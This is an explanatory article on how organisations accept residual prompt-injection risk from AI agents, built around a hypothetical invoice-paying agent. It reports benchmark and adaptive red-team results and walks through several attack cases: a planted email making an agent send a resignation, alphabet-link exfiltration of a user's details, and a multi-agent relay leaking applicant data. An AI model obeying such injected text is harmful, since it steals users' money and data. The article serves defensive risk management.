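# How Organizations Formally Accept Known, Unfixable Risks from Deployed AI Systems

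## Flaws in AI systems that no patch removes

Risk acceptance means that someone with authority decides to keep a known risk. Companies have long accepted risks in software, buildings and machinery, usually because a repair would cost more than the damage it prevents. Some AI systems pose a harder problem because they have flaws that everyone involved knows about but nobody can completely repair. An organization that deploys such a system takes on part of the risk from the first day.

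The clearest case is prompt injection in AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email or making payments. An agent is built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. Prompt injection is an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as content. The attack is "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the agent will find it, such as in an email or on a web page.

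A hypothetical company has given an AI agent access to its accounts inbox. The agent reads emails from suppliers, matches invoices to orders and schedules payments. Anyone can email that inbox, and if the agent follows instructions in a fraudulent email, it sends the company's money to a stranger.

Risk managers have four ways to treat a risk like this. The company can avoid it by keeping the agent away from payments, reduce it by adding controls such as a payment limit, transfer it by having an insurer or supplier agree to bear some of the financial loss, or accept it and carry on. In practice, companies combine these. Controls still leave some risk, called residual risk, and insurance pays out after a theft but does not prevent one. So unless the company avoids the activity, it accepts some of the risk, even if nobody signs a form.

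### The NCSC's argument

All of this supposes that the flaw will stay. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published an argument to that effect on 8 December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text in an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it as a command. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

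1. A large language model enforces no boundary between data and instructions inside a prompt.
2. Engineers fixed SQL injection by enforcing exactly that boundary.
3. So developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they mitigated SQL injection.

Language models have no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions, though training teaches them to do so in part. A model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. But developers also train models to give trusted instructions priority, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research with this aim, called Instruction Hierarchy. The training works rather well. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),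 the safety report published with the model. Because the distinction is learned, it still fails at some rate. David C describes such training as an attempt to overlay the distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it, which seems right.

The claim about SQL is also correct. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot treat the input as a command, whatever it contains. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. Still, a complete fix existed, and any single developer could adopt it.

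The two systems differ in purpose, which makes the outlook for agents even less encouraging. A programmer knows in advance what a database query should do, so the user's input never needs to change the command. The payment agent, however, is useful because supplier emails change what it does. For example, an invoice with a new due date should lead to a payment on that date. If the company cut every path from the email's content to the agent's actions, it would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from doing its job.

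David C concludes only that "there's a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the same way. The premises don't support the stronger claim that it is unfixable, because they concern current models and a future architecture might enforce a real boundary. The argument also doesn't establish how low the failure rate can go. A model with no guarantee could in principle fail once in a billion attempts, a rate that would worry few companies.

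The weaker conclusion is enough for a company deploying an agent in 2026 to act on, because no product on sale removes the problem. David C tells readers to beware of any that claims to "stop" it. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using. The designer should assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and should limit those tools with ordinary, non-AI safeguards. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model, and deciding not to use one is avoidance, the first of the four treatments.

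Two weeks later, on 22 December, OpenAI made much the same point about the agent in its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's reasoning differs from the NCSC's. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, where adversaries keep adapting, and adds that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The admission deserves some weight because OpenAI sells the browser agent and had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

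The same post describes how OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in its own agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the kind of attack its attacker had found, and expects repeating this process to make attacks steadily more expensive. The comparison with scams also suggests that a flaw can be tolerated without being fixed, since companies still let employees pay invoices even though people can be deceived.

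### Three senses of "unfixable"

People use "unfixable" for at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

Some flaws have no known fix. Prompt injection is one example at the level of the model. Researchers have tried many defences, and each has lowered the rate of successful attacks, but none guarantees a rate of zero. A company that accepts a risk because no fix is known should reassess it when research advances.

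Some flaws can be fixed only by removing a function the company wants. For example, an agent that never reads outside email can't be hijacked through it, but is also no use for paying suppliers. A company that keeps the function, and the flaw with it, is making a business choice that it can put a price on.

Some flaws can be fixed only by the vendor, because the organization using the model rents it and cannot retrain it. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic documented in a system card of September 2026, is an example. Anthropic runs filters that detect certain sensitive requests, such as those touching on cybersecurity, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one severe test on coding tasks, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Customers cannot repair this weakness, but for Anthropic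 it is an engineering problem, and the company writes that it is working on how its filters interact. A risk acceptance that says a flaw "cannot be fixed" therefore needs to name who cannot fix it.

A second persistent flaw is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. The payment agent might enter an invoice number that does not exist. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still made some. These conversations were unusually error-prone, so the test overstates how often ordinary users see errors. No one knows how to build a general-purpose model that never hallucinates, so the first sense applies to some extent. The second fits better, because a model that only copied from verified records would almost never hallucinate but would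 do very little of what people buy language models for. The trade-off is mild in narrow tasks, where the company can check each invoice number against its own orders without making the agent less useful.

Hallucination also involves no adversary. Nobody selects invoices to exploit the agent's weak points, so the error rate on a fair sample of last month's invoices is a decent guide to next month's. Such errors can still do harm. OpenAI also tested its agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even under its default policy of asking for confirmation, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

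### How far the rates had fallen by late 2026

The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed in a given test. For the best models, this rate fell sharply within a year.

Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It builds a benchmark from the winning entries, in partnership with model developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked against several models. The attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying data and causing unintended financial transactions. The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections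 better than rivals* reported rates as high as 92% for rival models on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | earlier version | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 version | not given | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 version | not given | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |
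| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 version | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 version | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | Anthropic |

Over ten attempts, the rate fell from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 0.7% for Fable 5.1. The attacks changed in between, so the size of the drop is approximate, but the rate almost certainly fell. OpenAI's internal tests also show improvement. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which reported the 3.77% figure in August, cautioned that it counts successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and is not the probability of a breach in a live system.

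Many other models appear more vulnerable. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, between 24% and 53% of attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against most models from other developers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection across many model families, found that 19.6% of attack runs without defences succeeded when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. Old and small models in the benchmark, such as Claude 3 Haiku, raise the average. A company that runs a cheap or ageing model should start its risk estimate from figures like these rather than from the headline figure in the latest system card.

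Buyers also depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. When VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026, Anthropic reported injection tests for coding, browsing, computer use and other tools, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of attack surface, and Google published no injection benchmark. OpenAI has since replaced that test with Gray Swan results because recent models had saturated it.

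### Why a low rate in a fixed test is not a ceiling

A fixed test runs a prewritten list of attacks against an agent and measures their average success rate. A determined attacker wants just one attack that works against that agent, and he can keep revising until he finds it. If *p(a)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds, the test estimates the mean of *p(a)* over the listed attacks, while the attacker looks for the largest *p(a)* among all the attacks he can devise. The mean can be 0.1% even if some attack outside the list works half the time.

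Anthropic's results show that an adaptive attacker can succeed far more often than a fixed benchmark suggests. On the coding scenarios of the fixed Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 just 0.3% of the time. Anthropic then used an adaptive attacker, an AI system that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios and that got 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A version trained for longer succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, cut that version's success rate to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

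The older fallback model accounts for the successes against Fable 5.1, as described above, but not for the whole gap. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, which had a 0.4% rate on the fixed benchmark, and some of the successful attempts hijacked Opus 5 itself.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a smaller gap of the same kind in agents that university researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH had hardened with a new training method. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the team had picked as known weak spots. The team also found that a large attack collection can consist mostly of rewordings. Later attacks succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks against a model retrained on 7,132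 successful attacks, but in 11 against one retrained on 4,282 attacks from a different tool. These are small numbers, but the pattern held in three of the team's four set-ups. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to have tested against thousands of attacks unless the vendor also says how many kinds there were.

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios and contrasted this with OpenAI's December statement. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. They are not a random sample. In Anthropic's September version of the browser test, red teamers had developed the attacks against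 an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks in that version succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 environments without safeguards, and in none with the full set of safeguards.

Even the fixed scores change when the test changes. The Decoder gave Opus 5's Gray Swan rate over 15 attempts as 2.0%. A later system card put it at 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

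The adaptive figures do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Anthropic calls its set-up deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face, whereas a real attacker does not know the target's configuration and risks detection with every failed attempt. Results also depend on what the agent does. A similar adaptive attacker succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Seven months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a 78.6% chance of a breach by the 200th attempt on a graphical interface, or 57.1% with safeguards. The company with the payment agent can use such tests to estimate a range, but it would have to attack its own agent to get a specific figure.

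### The payment agent in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the payment agent meets 50 hijack attempts a year and that each succeeds 2% of the time, even with any protection the vendor supplies. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.02 = 1 a year. In any given year, the chance of no successes is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and the chance of exactly one is about 37%. Otherwise there are two or more. If each success costs $40,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the agent saves.

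The estimate is very sensitive to the 2% figure. The expected loss would be $2,000 a year at the 0.1% measured for Fable 5.1 on a single attempt in the fixed benchmark, and $256,000 a year at the 12.80% that the stronger adaptive attacker reached against the same model with its probes on.

The 64% also assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, which measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 suggest is wrong. Under that assumption, its 4.7% success rate on one attempt would imply 38% over ten attempts and 99% over a hundred, but Gray Swan's benchmark measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because attempts succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so extra attempts add little in the harder scenarios.

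Suppose half of all such agents never yield, while the other half are weak and yield 4% of the time. The company has only one agent and does not know which kind it is. The expected annual loss is still $40,000, but the chance of at least one theft drops to about 44%, and companies with weak agents lose $80,000 a year on average. Under these assumptions, the first theft proves that the company's agent is weak, so the company should double its estimate of future losses from the same number of attempts.

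## Compensating controls for a flaw that stays

The company cannot repair the model inside its payment agent, but it can limit what a hijacked agent can do with the company's money. Security specialists use the term "compensating control" for a safeguard that replaces a required fix or control an organization cannot apply. The idea predates AI agents, and one of its most detailed definitions comes from the payment card industry.

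### What the standards require

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards. Under PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, a business may use a compensating control when a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control has to satisfy six criteria:

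1. It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It provides a similar level of defence.
3. It goes "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard.
4. It does not simply reuse safeguards that the standard already demands for the same item, although the business may combine those with new ones.
5. It addresses any extra risk that comes from missing the requirement.
6. It works now and in the future, so it cannot excuse a task that the business failed to do last year.

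An assessor checks all this every year. In guidance from June 2026, PCI SSC stressed that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a shorter definition in its glossary entry *compensating controls*, drawn from its SP 800-53 catalogue. These are controls that give "equivalent or comparable protection" and are used "in lieu of" those in a baseline, the starting set of controls for a system.

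Both definitions compare the safeguard with a particular missing control. A fix instead removes the flaw itself. A workaround keeps the work going but doesn't necessarily add protection, as when a clerk retypes invoices that the agent keeps misreading. An ordinary extra layer adds protection but doesn't replace a missing control, like the spam filter the company would run on its inbox anyway.

### When there is no original control

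Prompt injection fits these definitions awkwardly because no known control protects language models from it the way parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection. PCI SSC gives a similar example, in which a business cannot close a vulnerability because the vendor has not yet released an update. The business instead isolates part of its network, limits which devices can reach the vulnerable system and monitors the traffic. In that case, though, it is clear what the missing patch would do, so an assessor can judge the substitute against it.

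The company with the payment agent can write the missing requirement itself and measure its controls against it. PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, guidance from September 2025, offers a starting point in saying that businesses should protect AI in payment systems against attacks that aim to make fraudulent payments. The company might require that no text from outside cause a payment that nobody at the company authorised. This requirement concerns payments rather than the model's inner workings. Ordinary software that refuses to pay any account missing from a verified supplier list would then give much of the protection against theft by strangers that a perfect model would.

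PCI DSS already requires a business to restrict access to what each job needs and to keep logs, so where the standard covers an agent, neither measure would meet the "above and beyond" criterion on its own. If the payment agent never handles card data, it may fall outside PCI DSS, and the company would then be applying the criteria voluntarily.

The technical constraint is harder to defend. O'Connor and Bloomfield's slides for assessors, *All About INFI*, rule out business convenience and poor planning as reasons for a compensating control. A strict assessor could point out that the company could fix the flaw completely by having a clerk schedule the payments, and that objection is largely right. The constraint applies only if the agent must both read outside email and make payments, and the company has to justify that combination by more than convenience.

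PCI SSC also provides a worksheet for documenting the control. For the payment agent, a completed version might look like this.

| Worksheet field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and no vendor sells one that can |
| Compensating controls | A person approves every payment above $4,000; software halts the agent once unapproved payments to new accounts reach $4,000 |
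| Objective | No outside text causes a payment that nobody authorised |
| Identified risk | A hijacked agent can still send $4,000 before anyone looks |
| Validation | Testers attack the whole system and slip dummy frauds into the approval queue |
| Maintenance | The company retests after every model change |

### Taking powers away from the agent

The simplest design rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C recommends this rule, which comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security. For example, a supplier may submit an invoice and ask when the money will arrive, but may not schedule a payment. After reading a supplier's email, the agent should therefore only be able to file the invoice. Separate software that never reads the email can schedule the payment once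 the invoice matches an order.

The rule depends on knowing who wrote the text. A supplier's email may quote text from a stranger, or an attacker may control the supplier's mailbox. Under a cautious reading of the rule, the agent gets only the privileges of the least trusted person who could have written any part of what it reads.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the agent or no way to get the data out. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that outside communication is usually the easiest to remove.

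OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, uses fixed rules to limit outbound network requests. An injected instruction may still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. The mode also disables some functionality, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

Fixed rules can have holes too. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared in pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the last of these permissions with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following the links that spelled them out. Anthropic then closed the hole by removing the permission.

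The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can mislead a company worried about losing money. An agent with no confidential data could still pay a stranger if it reads untrusted email and controls a bank account. For that agent, the capability to restrict is the payment tool.

### Planning before reading

A more ambitious approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a prominent version, CaMeL, in 2025. It works in four steps:

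1. A privileged model reads only the company's instruction and writes a short program, such as "read the invoice, find the matching order, schedule the payment".
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin and permitted uses.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the company's policies. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the policies are themselves small pieces of code.

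An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, but it can change a value, such as the amount, or change which existing branch the program takes. A policy could block some of these attacks by refusing any payment whose account number came from an email.

The 2025 evaluation tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks were scored as successful. One was scored that way only because the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the text the benchmark searched for. The other was a payment made on instructions in a document, a case CaMeL's developers place outside their threat model.

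That second case closely resembles the payment agent's job. If the company tells the agent to pay what an invoice says, a fraudulent invoice can get paid without hijacking the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* found the same kinds of leftover cases in four independent systems and interprets them as a limit of this whole family of defences. The company needs another source of truth, such as its own purchase orders and supplier records.

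Later tests confirmed the security gain but found a larger loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL cut the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

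CaMeL's measured benefit is much smaller for the strongest models than the averages suggest. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but without it the rate was already zero on GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5. On these figures, a company with a strong model would give up much usefulness for little measured gain. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that its structure also blocks attacks that no benchmark contains, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks they used.

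They also ran CaMeL without policies, so a full deployment could have greater drawbacks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran the system without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks, whereas a filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are consistent with just 40 test cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than prompt- or filter-based defences.

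Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. In their example, one agent read job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as data, but then included it in a request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel reduced the attack success rate to zero. A company that splits its payment agent into an invoice reader and a payer would need the same separation.

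### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalised the approach. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to apply this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
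|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Manipulate the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
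| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles its answers unseen | Falsify an answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any data arrives; CaMeL is an example | Falsify values in the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications in their 2025 paper but did not measure attack rates or loss of usefulness, so they support the patterns only by argument. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness if it plans its actions before reading outside messages, because those messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. They also recommend combining patterns.

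The payment agent could combine several of these controls. A model without tools would extract the supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date, each in a strict format. Ordinary code would match them to an order and take the bank account from the company's records. An attacker could then falsify an amount or a date, but only within what the order allows. Changes of bank details and unusual requests to split a payment would go to a clerk instead of the agent.

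### Caps, approvals and logs

A spending cap limits how much money a hijacked agent can lose, but it does not prevent the hijack. *AI Principles* suggests limiting an AI system's total spending, how often it can pay, and which merchants it can pay. A cap on each payment is weak by itself, since ten payments of $4,000 add up to $40,000, so the company also needs a cap on the running total. Payment software that the agent cannot alter should enforce both caps.

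Human approval requires a person to authorize an action before the agent takes it. PCI SSC advises against giving AI systems any role that requires formally accepting responsibility, such as management approval, though a person may approve a class of routine actions in advance. Under the company's $4,000 threshold, one blanket approval covers actions below that amount, and each action above it needs its own approval.

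People who approve many requests soon stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

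Anthropic used the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an accounts clerk checking a large payment may well be more careful. In real use, Anthropic's customers rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of Claude's proposed plans. The difference may mean that people look harder at a few substantial decisions, which favours a high threshold, but an approver who almost never sees a fraud will still be tempted to approve without checking.

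Logs help organizations investigate an attack afterward, and sometimes detect it before it succeeds. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output along with every tool call, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal the attempt. For payments, this works best with a delay, such as the bank releasing money the next morning, so that someone has the night to act on an alert.

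### What approval does to the expected loss

The illustrative company expects one successful hijack a year, at a cost of $40,000. Suppose that it now pays $30,000 a year for human approval of payments above $4,000, and that its cap limits the unapproved total to the same amount. If reviewers catch every fraudulent large payment, each hijack still costs $4,000, because the attacker takes what he can get without approval. If reviewers wave through a share *m* of the large frauds, the expected annual loss is

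(1 − *m*) × $4,000 + *m* × $40,000 = $4,000 + $36,000 × *m*.

| Large frauds that reviewers approve | Expected loss | Expected loss plus cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 0% | $4,000 | $34,000 |
| 5% | $5,800 | $35,800 |
| 16.7% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 86.4%, as in Anthropic's experiment | $35,100 | $65,100 |

At best, approval cuts the expected loss by 90% and leaves the company only $6,000 ahead. That advantage disappears once reviewers miss one large fraud in six. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the company would spend $30,000 to save about $4,900. It can measure how often they miss frauds by putting dummy ones in the queue, which costs very little.

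The result also depends on the attack success rate, which the company knows only roughly. Even perfect reviewers would save only $36,000 per hijack, so at 50 attempts a year, approval pays for itself only if more than about 1.7% of attempts succeed. Approval would prevent $1,800 of losses a year at the 0.1% rate Fable 5.1 scored on the fixed benchmark, and $230,400 at the 12.80% rate an adaptive attacker reached.

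### A filter that is also a language model

Many companies will prefer to put a second model in front of the agent to filter incoming emails. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of attacks succeed against the agent and 10% get past the filter. The share that defeats both would be 0.2% only if the two failures were independent. In that case, the filter would cut the expected loss from $40,000 to $4,000 without any human reviewers.

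The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(beats both) = P(beats agent) × P(beats filter, given that it beats the agent).

The filter's 10% miss rate is an average over all attacks, but the company needs the miss rate among the few that fool the agent. If 60% of those also fool the filter, 1.2% of attacks succeed and the expected loss is $24,000. If all of them do, the filter doesn't reduce the loss. Either outcome is possible with an average miss rate of 10%.

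Overlap is likely because two language models may have learned from much the same text, and because an attacker who knows about the filter will keep only the attacks that pass both. Anthropic's experiment shows some overlap even between a model and people. The human testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116).

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its latest models with the classifier and its other safeguards on. Only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier contributes. Willison remains doubtful. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. The request looks routine, and he isn't sure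 how any version of the classifier could stop it. The equivalent for the payment agent is a polite email announcing a supplier's new bank details. Nothing in the email would lead either model to block it, because genuine suppliers send the same email.

The company can measure the overlap by collecting attacks that have beaten the agent and running the filter on those alone. Even if the filter catches all of 30 such attacks, its true miss rate on attacks like them could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A payment limit in ordinary code avoids the problem because it doesn't process the email. Human approval only partly avoids it, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice can fall for the same fraud. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice next to the supplier's record.

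## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Even with a person approving every payment above $4,000, and reviewers who catch every large fraud, the illustrative company expects to lose $4,000 a year to hijacks of its payment agent. It can spend more to reduce the loss, accept the loss, or stop using the agent for payments. To choose, it needs a rule for how much residual risk is acceptable. It should write that rule before it sees the estimate, because a manager who sets the limit afterwards can set it just above the estimate.

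### Appetite, tolerance and acceptance criteria

Companies often use "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "acceptance criterion" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organization has said it is willing to carry, usually in a broad statement from the board. Risk tolerance is the limit for one kind of risk, usually a number. ISO, the international standards body, instead defines tolerance as a readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment, and some finance departments use it to mean the acceptable variation around a target. An acceptance criterion is the rule that determines whether a specific residual risk is acceptable.

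All three should stay well inside what the organization could survive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an Oxford University research group, defines this limit, "risk bearing capacity", as the risk an organization can take without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals.

| Term | What it fixes | Illustrative entry for the payment company |
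|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The most it could lose and survive | $2 million in a year |
| Appetite | The amount and kind of risk it is willing to carry | Modest financial losses from automating office work, but no leaks of staff records |
| Tolerance | The limit for one kind of risk | $25,000 a year from payment fraud |
| Acceptance criterion | The rule for one decision | The chance that this agent loses more than $25,000 in a year is below 5% |

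Managers cannot decide a case from the appetite statement alone, because one will consider a $4,000 loss modest and another will consider a $40,000 loss modest. They can decide it using the criterion, but the criterion covers only one agent. If the company ran 20 agents that each just met it, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one lost more than $25,000 in a year would be about 64%. Someone therefore has to add up the accepted risks as well as judge each one.

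### Cost against benefit

The simplest test compares a safeguard's yearly cost with the expected loss it removes. Human approval of large payments costs the company $30,000 and removes $36,000 of expected loss, so it passes. Having people approve small payments too would cost another $20,000 a year and remove the last $4,000 of expected loss. Because this second control would cost five times what it saves, the company would reject it under this test and accept the remaining $4,000 risk. Courts make a similar comparison when they judge negligence.

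The company should compare cost and benefit for each safeguard separately. Together, the two safeguards cost $50,000 and remove $40,000 of risk, so they aren't worth buying as a package, even though the first pays for itself. A manager who disliked approvals could therefore present them as a single proposal and reject both.

A more serious weakness is that expected loss treats $4,000 every year the same as $4 million once in a thousand years, and this company could not survive losing $4 million. Ziosi and colleagues also note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings, and to harms that are hard to quantify. The payment agent is a favourable case because most of the harm is stolen money, and a cap limits it. A hospital whose agent could alter a prescription would have to put a price on an injury before it could run the test.

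### Gross disproportion

British safety law leans further towards the safeguard. The duty is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a safeguard costs *C* and removes an expected loss of *B*, the company may refuse it only when

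*C* > *k* × *B*,

where *k* is the disproportion factor. The plain cost test is the case *k* = 1.

For the second control, *C*/*B* is 5, so the company may refuse it if the factor is 3 but must pay the $20,000 if the factor is 10. The law does not fix the factor. As reference points, British engineers usually cite the factors used in the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

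Those numbers concerned deaths and injuries. A company that risks only its own money has little reason to use a factor above 1, because overspending on a safeguard loses money just as theft does. A higher factor makes sense when other people bear the harm, or when the company suspects its estimate is too low.

The estimate may well be too low. At 50 attempts a year, approval of small payments removes $200,000 × *p*, where *p* is the attack success rate, and approval of large payments removes $1.8 million × *p*. Each test therefore implies a lowest success rate at which the company must buy each control:

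| Test | Approval of large payments ($30,000) | Approval of small payments ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost test | 1.7% | 10% |
| Gross disproportion, factor 3 | 0.56% | 3.3% |
| Gross disproportion, factor 10 | 0.17% | 1% |

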